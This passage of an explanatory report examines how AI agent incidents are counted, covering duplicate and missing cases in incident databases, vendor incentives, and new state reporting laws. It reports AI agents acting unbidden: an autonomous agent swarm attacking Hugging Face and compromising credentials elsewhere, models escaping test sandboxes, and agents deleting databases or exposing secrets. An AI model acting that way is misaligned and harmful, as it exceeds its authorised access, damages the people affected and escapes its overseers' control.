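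The second entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, does not name the agent's operator. The model writes each summary when the monitor adds the event, and the monitor collects further articles for only four days. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The OECD warns that late articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so the monitor may well have counted the attack twice, once with an unknown operator and once with OpenAI. Another entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), is dated the day after Hugging Face's announcement. It describes attacks by agents in general terms and may partly repeat the same news.

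Some entries do not describe an event. OECD's *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025) is about a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security. The company reported that 99% of organisations had experienced attacks on their AI systems within a year. The model that labelled the entry treated this figure as evidence of actual harm, although attacks can fail.

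The monitor is better suited to measuring what journalists write about. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses it to compare the share of coverage that different risks receive over time.

Other databases avoid some of these problems. The AI Incident Database groups 12 reports about the Hugging Face attack under one incident. Its totals are still a poor measure of agent incidents, because it covers every kind of harm from AI. TechRound reports that 179 of the 346 cases the database logged in 2025 involved fake audio, video or images. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* covers only agents and records demonstrations separately from real harm, though it too belongs to a company that sells AI security.

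### Missing cases and repeated ones

Some incidents never reach these lists because the victims do not notice them, as happened after Anthropic's tests. Even testers can be slow to notice. The UK AI Security Institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for its July test, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

Companies that do notice an incident may not disclose it. Halamish and Tokarev think this is especially common with exposed passwords, because a company that quickly replaces one may see no reason to tell anybody. A deleted database is harder to hide from customers when the service stops working. This may help explain why their study contains 65 deletions but only 22 exposures of data or secrets.

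AI developers can also choose what to disclose. As of July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had publicly reported that a model had escaped its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and others could have had such incidents without reporting them. Meta has since disclosed one.

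Other errors make the totals too high. Cyera's study drew on both the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, so it could count the same event more than once unless someone recognised and removed the duplicates. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI later found they had compromised credentials on four other platforms. This could count as one incident or as five, one for each affected platform.

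Security companies add to both problems. They see incidents their customers never make public, but they have a commercial reason to publish the most alarming ones and to define the problem broadly.

There is little reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they affect different cases. Dramatic failures get repeated coverage, while quiet leaks go unrecorded. Changes in reporting can also create a false trend. If the public learned of one incident in 20 last year and one in 10 this year, the reported count would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

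### Has AI increased the number of attacks?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored hackers use AI. It could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. The amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families had risen by 92.7%, but the report judges AI's contribution to the growth in data theft to be limited and probably less important than other factors. It adds that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

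In their February report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, because the models tended to lose track of what they were doing and get stuck on simple errors. They also wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. The Hugging Face intrusion in July made both statements out of date. OpenAI's agents, working in large numbers, kept that attack going for two and a half days.

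Bengio and colleagues wrote that people still set the strategy in AI-assisted attacks and stepped in when the AI failed. Anthropic's September findings suggest that this remains true of most of the operations the company investigated. It was not true of the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had ordered it.

The report's main judgement about how often this happens therefore stands. The intrusion proves that autonomous attacks are possible, but even several attacks cannot show that AI has made break-ins more common.

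### What the new reporting laws will reveal

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| State | Usual deadline for a report | What the state or companies will publish |
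|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | An annual summary with the companies' names removed |
| New York | 72 hours | Annual reports on AI safety, from 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Annual reports on incidents, from 2029, and redacted audits of developers |

In Illinois, the 72 hours for reporting an incident begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That should make it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation.

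Few of the known incidents would qualify as critical safety incidents under New York's AI safety law. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds. Two involve death or injury, after either unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. The third is a catastrophe, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The California State Assembly's analysis of that state's bill put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far above the harm from stolen emails or a small company's deleted database.

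At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a California emergency official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. California's law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. New York's law would probably have made no difference, because its definition is so similar.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Because the threshold for reporting is so high, an absence of reports could mean either that no incident had met it or that companies were ignoring the law.

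California's law exempts individual reports from public records requests, so the public will not see them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A researcher with only the anonymised annual summary may be unable to tell whether it includes a case already in the news.

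The reports may also be too brief to explain what went wrong. New York requires the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and the reasons it qualifies for reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that understanding why an agent caused harm requires details that existing reporting doesn't provide, such as the user's prompts.

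The three laws also apply only to developers of the most advanced models. If a retailer's AI sales agent emails a customer list to a stranger, these laws don't require the retailer to report it. California separately requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but the notice may not mention that an agent was involved.

Mandatory audits in Illinois may provide a different kind of evidence. From January 2028, large developers must pay for an annual audit by independent auditors with expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Auditors will assess whether developers comply with the law and how good their internal controls are, so the audits could reveal that a developer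 is poorly equipped to detect incidents even if it has never reported one.
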